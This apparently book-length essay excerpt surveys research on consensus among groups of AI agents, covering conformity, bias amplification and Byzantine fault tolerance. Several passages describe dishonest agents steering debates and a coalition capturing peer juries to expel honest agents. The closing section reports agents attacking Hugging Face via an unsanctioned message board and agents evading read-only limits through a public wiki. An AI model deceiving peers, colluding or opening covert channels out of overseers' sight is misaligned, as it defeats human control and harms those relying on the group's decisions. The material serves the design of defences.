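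This would test the agents' agreement as a prediction. To test it by Habermas's standard, researchers would also have to show the residents the agents' decision and the reasons for it, and ask whether they accept it. Residents whose side lost would give the most informative answers. If they accepted the decision about as often as the losing participants in a human discussion accepted its result, a city would have some reason to delegate to the agents. If they accepted it no more often than the result of a vote without discussion, the city might as well hold the vote.

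## How large groups of agents reach agreement without reasons

Habermas's standard gives weight to an agreement only if better arguments produced it. Large groups of agents can agree without anyone offering an argument, even when there is nothing to argue about.

### Following the majority

De Marzo, Castellano and Garcia gave groups of agents a choice between two meaningless options in *AI agents can coordinate beyond human scale* (2024; published in *Science Advances* in 2026). Each agent started with one option at random. The program picked one agent at a time, showed it the current choices of all the others and asked it to choose again. The agents had no memory of earlier choices, and the prompt didn't tell them to agree or reward them for agreeing.

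In groups of 50, GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus agents all ended up on the same option in each of 20 runs. GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3 Haiku agents never did. One number accounts for most of the difference. Let m be the share of agents holding option A minus the share holding option B. For nearly every model, the chance that an agent chooses A is close to

P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(βm)]

where tanh is an S-shaped function running from −1 to 1, and β, the "majority force", measures how strongly the agent follows the majority. Suppose 30 of the 50 agents hold A, so m = 0.2. With β = 0, the agent is tossing a coin. With β = 1, it chooses A about 60% of the time, which only maintains the existing majority. With β = 3, it chooses A 77% of the time, so a small lead that arose by chance tends to grow.

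Complete agreement takes a stronger force, because in a large group somebody usually strays. When everyone else holds A, an agent still chooses B with a probability of about e^(−2β). Among N agents, the expected number of strays falls below one only if

β > (ln N)/2

which is about 2.0 for 50 agents and 3.5 for 1,000. For most models, β also falls as the group gets larger, so each model has a size beyond which full agreement becomes very unlikely. That size was about 30 agents for Llama 3 70B, 80 for GPT-4o and 1,000 for GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3.5 Sonnet was still well above the threshold at 1,000, the largest group tested.

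Models with higher MMLU scores generally had higher limits. De Marzo and colleagues compare these limits with the 150 to 300 people in a typical informal human group, but the comparison is loose because those people don't get a complete list of everyone's opinions before they speak. In *1,000 AI Agents Started Agreeing Without Anyone Telling Them To*, Öz (2026) quotes De Marzo as saying that the results don't show agents can already work together on complex tasks.

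Following the majority is sensible when the options are equally good, as when choosing which side of the road to drive on, but it becomes a problem when one option is wrong.

### Wrong answers and unwanted opinions

In *Artificial intelligence agents spontaneously conform to the majority opinion*, Dolan (2026) describes two follow-up preprints as evidence that agents can adopt incorrect answers and "unsafe values". The claim about incorrect answers is fair, but "unsafe values" overstates the evidence.

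The preprint *Conformity and Social Impact on AI Agents* (Bellina, De Marzo and Garcia, 2026) adapts Solomon Asch's conformity experiments from the 1950s. A model receives an image and a simple question, such as which of two lines is as long as a third. The prompt then lists wrong answers that other participants have supposedly given, and the model has to reply with a single letter.

The models could do the task when answering alone. After seeing ten wrong answers, some gave the wrong answer almost every time, while the error rate of a few large ones levelled off after three or four. Qwen2.5 32B conformed more when the colours it had to compare were harder to tell apart, and when the wrong answers came from "scientists" or "judges" instead of "kids" or "chatbots". It conformed much less if even a fifth of the listed answers were right. As in Kumarappan and Mujoo's experiments with Llama,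 the model could not reason before answering, so these results describe its first reaction.

The preprint on values is De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies*. It repeats the original procedure with nine models, mostly in groups of 50, but replaces the meaningless options with 100 pairs of opposing opinions. Models lean towards some opinions, so the formula gains a bias term, h:

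P(m) = ½[1 + tanh(β(m + h))]

With h = 0.2, an agent is undecided only when 60% of the others hold the opinion it leans against.

Gemma 3 27B groups that started evenly split between "gender self-identification" and "biological sex classification" always settled on the first. When 90% of the agents started with the second, nearly every group stayed there. Groups choosing between renewable energy and fossil fuels settled on renewable energy wherever they started. In theory, a group can get stuck on the opinion it leans against if β is above 1 and the size of h is below

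√(1 − 1/β) − (1/β) artanh √(1 − 1/β)

This limit is 0.27 for β = 2 and 0.43 for β = 3, so agents that conform more can get stuck despite a stronger bias. More than 60% of the opinion pairs fell below the limit for Gemma 3 27B, about 60% for Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and about 30% for GPT-5 Mini. Simulations that started with 95% of agents on the disfavoured side mostly got stuck where the theory predicted.

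De Marzo and colleagues call these outcomes "collective misalignment", but they mean only that a group holds the opposite of what it would have chosen from an even split. The experiment shows that individual agents' opinions may not predict the group's. It doesn't show agents adopting unsafe values, because some pairs are harmless, such as cats and dogs, and others are political questions on which people disagree. The researchers also turned reasoning off or to a minimum in models that offered it, and agents that could think first might hold out longer.

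### The naming game

In those experiments every agent sees the whole group, but in the naming game an agent meets only one other agent at a time. The program draws two agents at random, and each picks one of two words without seeing the other's choice. If the words match, both agents gain 100 points, and if not, both lose 50. Each agent remembers its last five meetings, and its prompt doesn't mention the wider group. The agents try only to match their current partner, yet the whole group usually ends up using the same word.

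In *Group size effects and collective misalignment in LLM multi-agent systems*, Flint, Aiello and colleagues (2026) ran this game with QwQ-32B, Phi-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 on eleven word pairs, such as "man" and "woman". To simulate thousands of agents, they worked out in advance how likely each model was to say each word after every possible set of memories.

A GPT-4o agent with no memories was about equally likely to say "White" or "African". Yet 60% of groups of three settled on "African", as did 72% of groups of ten, 98% of groups of 100 and nearly all groups of 1,000. Early luck decides the outcome in a small group but averages out in a large one, where a slight bias toward one word decides the outcome every time. The group size at which the outcome became certain ranged from two agents to about 10,000, depending on the model and the words.

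Interaction could also reverse a preference. A Llama agent on its own preferred "straight" to "gay", but groups of six or more tended to settle on "gay". When the choice was between "her" and "his", agents of all four models started with nearly the same preferences, but QwQ and Phi groups settled on "her" while GPT-4o and Llama groups settled on "his".

A group can have a bias that none of its members shows. Every agent in the group follows the same rule, and a rule that treated both words alike would favour neither, so the bias must come from how an agent responds to its memories. For example, an agent might give up one word more readily than the other after a failed match. Researchers could detect this by giving an agent a series of invented histories, but not by asking for its first choice.

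In one version, agents also gave short reasons for their choices. The bias still appeared and grew with group size. However, neither word was better, so agents had no good reason to choose one over the other.

### Averaging and its limits

Opinions can also be matters of degree. In the DeGroot model, which the statistician Morris DeGroot published in 1974, each person repeatedly replaces their estimate with a weighted average of the group's estimates. Suppose three agents put the chance that the bridge is unsafe at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.9. If they weight one another equally, each moves to

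(0.2 + 0.4 + 0.9) / 3 = 0.5

and they agree after one round, without anyone explaining an estimate. If they all give the third agent half the weight and the others a quarter each, they agree on 0.6.

An average can't be higher than the highest number in it or lower than the lowest. With x(i,t) as agent i's estimate at round t, every estimate therefore stays within the initial range:

min x(j,0) ≤ x(i,t) ≤ max x(j,0)

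These three agents can never go below 0.2 or above 0.9, however long they continue.

Groups of language models can move outside the range of their initial estimates. In *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation*, Pokharel and Dantu (2026) had three agents diagnose a disease from a list of symptoms. In each of five rounds, each agent read its own last answer and one neighbour's, with explanations, and then gave new probabilities. In one run with Llama 3.1 70B, the probability of the right disease rose from 0.60 to 0.93, higher than any agent's first estimate. Estimates of the right disease exceeded the initial range by more than 0.10 in 77% of Llama runs, 23% of Qwen3-32B runs and 27% of gpt-oss-20b runs.

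Pokharel and Dantu explain this with a hidden "anchor", a belief that keeps pulling an agent's estimate toward it whatever its neighbour says. Adding anchors explained 44% of the variation in how Llama's estimates changed in held-out runs, compared with about 5% for averaging. For gpt-oss, adding anchors made predictions worse. The researchers acknowledge that the result is based on one model and that they inferred the anchors from its answers rather than finding them inside it.

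Leaving the range can also be good reasoning rather than a sign of such a belief. If three agents each have independent evidence that raises a probability from 50% to 70%, the combined odds are (7/3)³, or about 13 to 1, which is a probability of 93%. But Pokharel and Dantu's agents had all read the same symptoms, so their confidence rose without any new evidence. Llama was also the least accurate of the three models: its groups ended up favouring the right disease in 43% of runs, compared with 57% for the other two.

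*When Is Emergent Consensus Real?* (2026) found behaviour closer to DeGroot's among the Claude and GPT agents that changed their views. Their new positions depended mainly on their previous ones and hardly at all on where they had started. The study also found a pull towards particular values that depended on the topic. On numerical facts, this pull could move agents up from 15 towards a value well inside the 0 to 100 scale, so the limits of the scale can't explain it. Those limits might explain the pull on opinion statements, where the value was close to 0. A group under such a pull can reach a final position that the average of its first opinions would not predict.

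### A threshold for biased consensus

Okawa (2026), in *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, asks when a slight bias takes over a whole group. With λ as each agent's conformity, z as the number of others it sees, b as its bias and T as the sampling temperature, the group's average position in the next round is roughly

m(t + 1) = tanh[(λz m(t) + b)/T]

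The expression λz/T plays the same role as De Marzo's β, and its threshold is also about 1. With four neighbours and λ = 0.2, its value is 0.8 at a temperature of 1, so a small bias stays fairly small. At a temperature of 0.5, its value is 1.6, and the group tends towards unanimity. In groups of realistic size, the change from one behaviour to the other is gradual.

Okawa tested 11 models on choices with no right answer, such as whether Jane or John should get a management task. At low temperatures, even weak biases led to near-unanimity. In a more realistic test, ten GPT-4.1 Nano agents built share portfolios, and at low temperatures they agreed within a round or two to invest heavily in American companies. Mixing GPT-4.1, Llama 405B and DeepSeek in one group weakened the biased consensus, as the theory predicted.

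Low temperature can also produce agreement without conformity. A model that chooses John over Jane 60% of the time at a temperature of 1 would choose him about 98% of the time at 0.1, so its copies would nearly all agree before reading one another's answers. In the portfolio test, bias grew from round to round, which is better evidence that the agents influenced one another.

The formula also fits poorly with other measurements. It implies that agents conform more as the temperature falls and as they see more neighbours. But De Marzo and colleagues found no significant difference in how agents responded to a majority at temperatures between 0.1 and 0.5, and their earlier study found that β usually falls in larger groups. Okawa used a wider range of temperatures and much smaller groups, which may explain part of the disagreement. For now, there is stronger evidence that a threshold exists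 than that the formula predicts where it lies.

### Mathematics and politics

The largest of these studies, *Physics of Agents* (El, Paeng and colleagues, 2026), lets agents give reasons. It simulated more than 10,000 groups, most of them with 32 agents running on GPT-4o mini, Gemma 3n E4B, Qwen3.5-9B or Llama 3.1 8B. The groups discussed mathematics problems with two possible answers or political statements such as "Mandatory vaccination violates bodily autonomy". For mathematics, each agent had seen the solution to a different problem, and for politics, each had the profile of a different person. In each of eight rounds, agents sent their position and one supporting reason to the agents they were connected to. The program labelled each connection as friendly or unfriendly.

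On mathematics, majorities switched from wrong to correct more often than the reverse for all four models. On political statements, three of the four models drifted toward the political right. Individual agents mostly started with weak opinions and became more committed, whether or not the question had a correct answer.

El and colleagues then fitted a formula that predicts an agent's next position from its profile, the question and its neighbours' positions, without using the content of their messages. On new questions it scored 76% to 85% for mathematics and 75% to 86% for politics, where always predicting no change would score 50%. It scored about 80% in groups of 64 that mixed GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Knowing who holds which position is therefore enough to predict most changes. This doesn't prove that the reasons had no effect, because an agent's reason always supports its position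 and the formula can't separate the two.

For mathematics, they also allowed neighbours with right and wrong answers to have different weights in the formula. The table shows the total pull of a friendly neighbour, in the formula's units.

| Model | Neighbour with the right answer | Neighbour with the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 3.22 | 2.91 |
| Gemma 3n E4B | 1.30 | 1.16 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 2.04 | 1.78 |
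| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.12 | 1.81 |

In every model, right answers have more influence than wrong ones, which El and colleagues offer as the reason groups improve. But the advantage is only 11% to 17%, so two friendly neighbours with the wrong answer easily outweigh one with the right answer.

The extra pull may not come from the neighbours, because an agent that reconsiders a problem may find the right answer by itself, as many of Hao's agents did. The formula estimates this tendency only roughly, from the agent's profile and the question. If the estimate is too low, the formula will attribute the agent's own corrections to neighbours who already had the right answer. El and colleagues didn't include agents that reconsidered alone, and they leave to future work experiments that change the messages or connections.

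Alternatively, agents may respond more to whichever answer their model was already likely to give. That answer is often correct in mathematics and might be the more right-wing one in politics, so a single mechanism could produce both the gain in accuracy and the political drift. Researchers could check this by fitting the same formula to the political statements, with separate weights for left-wing and right-wing neighbours. If right-wing neighbours had more influence by a similar margin, the greater influence of correct agents in mathematics would be weak evidence that groups respond to the truth.

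## Whether agreement survives faulty or dishonest agents

No agent in these large-group experiments was trying to mislead the others, but some groups will contain agents that malfunction or lie. Computer scientists studied this problem long before language models existed, because systems such as a bank's must keep running when one computer sends bad data.

### Generals and traitors

*The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) describes generals camped around an enemy city who must agree on a plan by messenger, although some may be traitors. A good procedure needs safety, which means that the loyal generals never settle on a wrong or contradictory plan, and liveness, which means that they do settle on a plan.

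Lecture notes from Imperial College London explain why three generals can't cope with one traitor. Suppose a lieutenant receives the order "attack" from the commander, but the other lieutenant reports that the commander told him to retreat. If the other lieutenant is lying, the first should obey the order. If the commander is the traitor and sent different orders, attacking could leave the two loyal lieutenants following different plans. The first lieutenant sees the same messages in both cases, so he can't tell who the traitor is. With a third lieutenant, each can compare three versions of the order and follow the majority.

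In general, a group needs at least 3f + 1 members to tolerate f traitors, so four members tolerate one. A vote shows where the number comes from. Suppose n agents vote, f of them are dishonest, and an answer needs k votes to win. A dishonest agent can tell some agents that it votes "close" and others that it votes "keep open". Both answers can then appear to win if each also has k − f honest votes, which is possible when 2(k − f) ≤ n − f. To rule this out, the group needs

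k > (n + f)/2

But the dishonest agents may also refuse to vote, so the honest ones must be able to reach k without them:

k ≤ n − f

Both conditions can hold only if n is greater than 3f. The five bridge agents can therefore tolerate one dishonest member if they require four votes. If they required only three and the honest agents split two to two, the dishonest agent could vote for both answers and give each one enough votes to win. Tolerating two dishonest members would require at least seven agents.

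### Which assumptions fail for language models

In the classical problem, an honest member follows its procedure whatever the traitors tell it. However, Wynn and colleagues found that language models often give up correct answers after reading other agents' reasoning, so one dishonest agent may persuade honest ones to vote for its answer. The number of faulty votes can then grow during the discussion, but the bound assumes that it never exceeds f.

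The bound is also of little use if members tend to fail together. If all five bridge agents run on one model, a flaw in that model could make all of them faulty at once. To tolerate one faulty model, the city would need agents running on at least four different models, and even those models might make some of the same mistakes.

Even an honest agent can do damage. In *A multi-agent vision-language debate framework for zero-shot crop disease diagnosis*, Grok-4.20 was among the less accurate of three models and changed only 1.3% of its own verdicts, but a different model cited Grok's reasoning for 324 changes of verdict.

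In an ordinary debate, however, the harness easily removes one classical difficulty by sending every agent the same messages, so no agent can send different votes to different agents. The harness can also guarantee a single outcome by counting the votes and announcing the result. Dishonest votes can still decide a close result. One dishonest agent can decide a three-to-two vote, but it would have to persuade others to change the outcome of a four-to-one vote.

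### Agreeing on a number

*Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement without a program to count for them. Each agent started with a random whole number between 0 and 50, and no number was better than another. In each round, each agent proposed a number, gave a reason, read the other proposals and voted on whether to stop. A game ended when two-thirds of the agents voted to stop, or after 50 rounds. It succeeded if all the honest agents then held the same number and at least one honest agent had started with it.

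Even with no dishonest agents, only 41.6% of games succeeded. Qwen3-14B succeeded in 67.4% and the smaller Qwen3-8B in 15.8%. The success rate fell from 46.6% with four agents to 33.3% with sixteen. Merely mentioning possible dishonest agents in the prompt also lowered Qwen3-14B's success rate, from 75.4% without the warning to 59.1% with it.

A few lines of ordinary code would have done better. If every agent announces its starting number and then adopts the lowest one announced, an honest group agrees after one round. This is a good reason to have the harness apply the decision rule instead of asking the agents to notice when they have agreed.

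Berdoz and colleagues then added one to four dishonest agents to groups of eight honest ones running on Qwen3-14B. They report that the success rate collapsed with just one dishonest agent, although a group of nine should tolerate two under the classical bound. Most failures were of liveness, meaning that the game ran out of time. The groups rarely settled on an invalid result.

That pattern partly reflects the design. The dishonest agents were instructed to prevent agreement, not to steer the group towards a particular number, so the experiment provides little evidence of how easily they could have steered it. The honest agents' instructions were also inconsistent. One line required all agents to propose the same number to win, while another required this only of the honest agents. An agent that followed the first line would keep waiting for a dishonest agent to agree. With clearer instructions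 or larger models, the collapse might have been less severe.

### Agreeing on the wrong answer

A dishonest agent can do more harm when a question has a right answer and the agent argues for a wrong one. In *When collaboration fails* (*Scientific Reports*, 2026), Kraidia, Qaddara and colleagues placed one persuasive dishonest agent in debates among language models. The agent lowered the system's accuracy by 10% to 40% and increased agreement on wrong answers by more than 30%, which is a failure of safety.

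Adding agents, adding rounds and using simple defensive prompts did not reliably help. Kraidia and colleagues also found that retrieving documents could make a dishonest agent's flawed arguments more credible. Pitre and colleagues had found that searching for documents helped groups of agents, but no agent in those groups was trying to mislead the others. Retrieval is a safer defence when an agent can check the original document than when it must rely on another agent's account.

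Many systems leave the final decision to one agent that consults the others. Ko, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Social Dynamics as Critical Vulnerabilities that Undermine Objective Decision-Making in LLM Collectives*, tested this arrangement with six models, including Qwen2.5 7B, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku. The deciding agent read the answers and reasons of five other agents, then gave its own answer. The number of dishonest agents among the five varied from zero to five. The questions covered academic subjects, social bias and the choice of software tools.

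Most models withstood one or two dishonest advisers out of five, but their accuracy collapsed with three. Qwen2.5 7B became less accurate with just one, and Gemma 3 12B fell below 10% accuracy when all five were dishonest. A reasoning model was similarly vulnerable when it made the decision. More capable dishonest advisers did more damage, as did longer arguments.

Following three advisers out of five is reasonable if advisers are usually honest. But when the deciding agent could solve the question alone, five honest advisers generally left its accuracy unchanged or raised it slightly. Suppose honest advice raises accuracy by two percentage points and a dishonest majority lowers it by 40. Consulting the group then improves accuracy on average only if dishonest majorities occur in fewer than one case in 21. Honest advice would help much more on a hidden-profile task.

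In several tasks, dishonest advisers running on Qwen2.5 14B misled Qwen agents more than those running on GPT-4o did. Ko and colleagues suggest that a model's arguments are more persuasive to models from the same family. If so, a group of related models would be worse at resisting dishonesty as well as at noticing honest mistakes.

### A hundred agents and their juries

A group can try to find and remove dishonest agents as well as resist them. Google DeepMind tested this in *AI Agents Can Self-Govern*, a paper posted on 4 December 2026. According to EconoTimes' *AI Agents Caught Every Fraudulent Proof Until Coalitions Captured Peer Juries* (2026), 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean 4, a language in which software can check proofs. Most ran on Gemini 4 models. The researchers ran more than 200 simulations under 37 conditions.

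When agents had no means of enforcement, 44% to 50% of all proofs were fraudulent, and these accumulated in the agents' shared library. When agents could review one another's work and impose sanctions through juries, they retracted every fraudulent proof, expelled every offender and punished no honest agents in the runs tested. Nobody had specifically told them to monitor one another.

A dishonest coalition of about half the agents could take over juries of peers and use them to remove honest agents. Independent juries and designated "police" juries resisted these takeovers better.

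Suppose a program draws jurors at random from a large group and the jury decides by majority. The table gives the chance that dishonest jurors control the jury, which shows why it is so dangerous for half the group to be dishonest.

| Dishonest share of the group | Jury of 5 | Jury of 25 |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 6% | Under 0.1% |
| 30% | 16% | 2% |
| 40% | 32% | 15% |
| 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 60% | 68% | 85% |

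Larger juries are safer when the coalition is a minority of the group, make no difference when it is exactly half, and do harm when it is a majority. This is Condorcet's theorem applied to dishonesty instead of error. Expelling honest agents strengthens the coalition. If a coalition of 50 agents in a group of 100 expels ten honest ones, its share rises to 56% and its chance of controlling the next jury of five rises to about 60%.

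Half of a group of AI agents can be faulty or dishonest more easily than half of a group of people, who would usually have to be recruited into a conspiracy separately. One operator can run many copies of an agent, and one flaw in a widely used model can affect every agent that runs on it. A rule that gives each agent a vote is therefore only as safe as the rule for admitting agents.

The juries' success against fraud may also be hard to repeat elsewhere. A juror who doubts a Lean proof can have software check it, but has no comparable check for agent 3's remark about a measurement error and may end up choosing between two persuasive accounts.

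### What the defences need

An independent jury needs jurors whom the coalition can't appoint, expel or persuade. Drawing them from outside the group solves the first two problems, but it gives power to whoever chooses them. Persuasion is harder to prevent because debaters can learn to exploit a judge. Like judges, jurors therefore need to run on different models and have access to the original evidence.

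Outside verification, which tests agents' claims without relying on their word, removes much of the need to trust them, because their agreement can't make a wrong proof correct. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) describes a system in which one agent writes a proof, Lean checks it, and a fresh reviewer examines the result. The system also checks which assumptions the proof depends on.

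*Trustworthy Numerical Software in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that a program for comparing Lean proofs with their statements confirms only that a proof establishes the statement as written. The statement itself may misrepresent the original problem. Palomar, a registry of Lean proofs that opened in August 2026, therefore adds an AI review of whether each formal statement fairly represents the informal one, though its policy says that this is not expert review. Another safeguard is to fix a statement's wording and have two reviewers other than its author approve it before anyone writes the proof.

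The bridge example has the same gap. A program can confirm that 38 is more than 30, but not that the inspectors measured the right girder or that 30% is the right limit. It also has nothing to check on a question of value, such as the ambulance delay.

The easiest defence to set up is limiting who sees whose answers. If the harness collects every agent's vote before any discussion, a dishonest agent has one vote and no chance to persuade the others. But honest agents then can't correct one another or combine what they know. As a compromise, the agents could vote privately, exchange only pointers to evidence, such as a row in the table, and then vote again. Agent 4 could still direct the others to the 38%, but agent 5 would never learn which answer was winning.

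These limits work only if the agents have no other way to communicate. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examines a case in which OpenAI agents went outside their instructions and used an unsanctioned message board to organise an attack on the AI platform Hugging Face. *More than Independent* (2026) describes agents that were supposed to read the internet without writing on it but exchanged information through a public wiki. Agents made about 17,000 edits to the wiki in May and June 2026. Whoever runs a group of agents therefore has to control every place where they can leave text, including places meant for something else.
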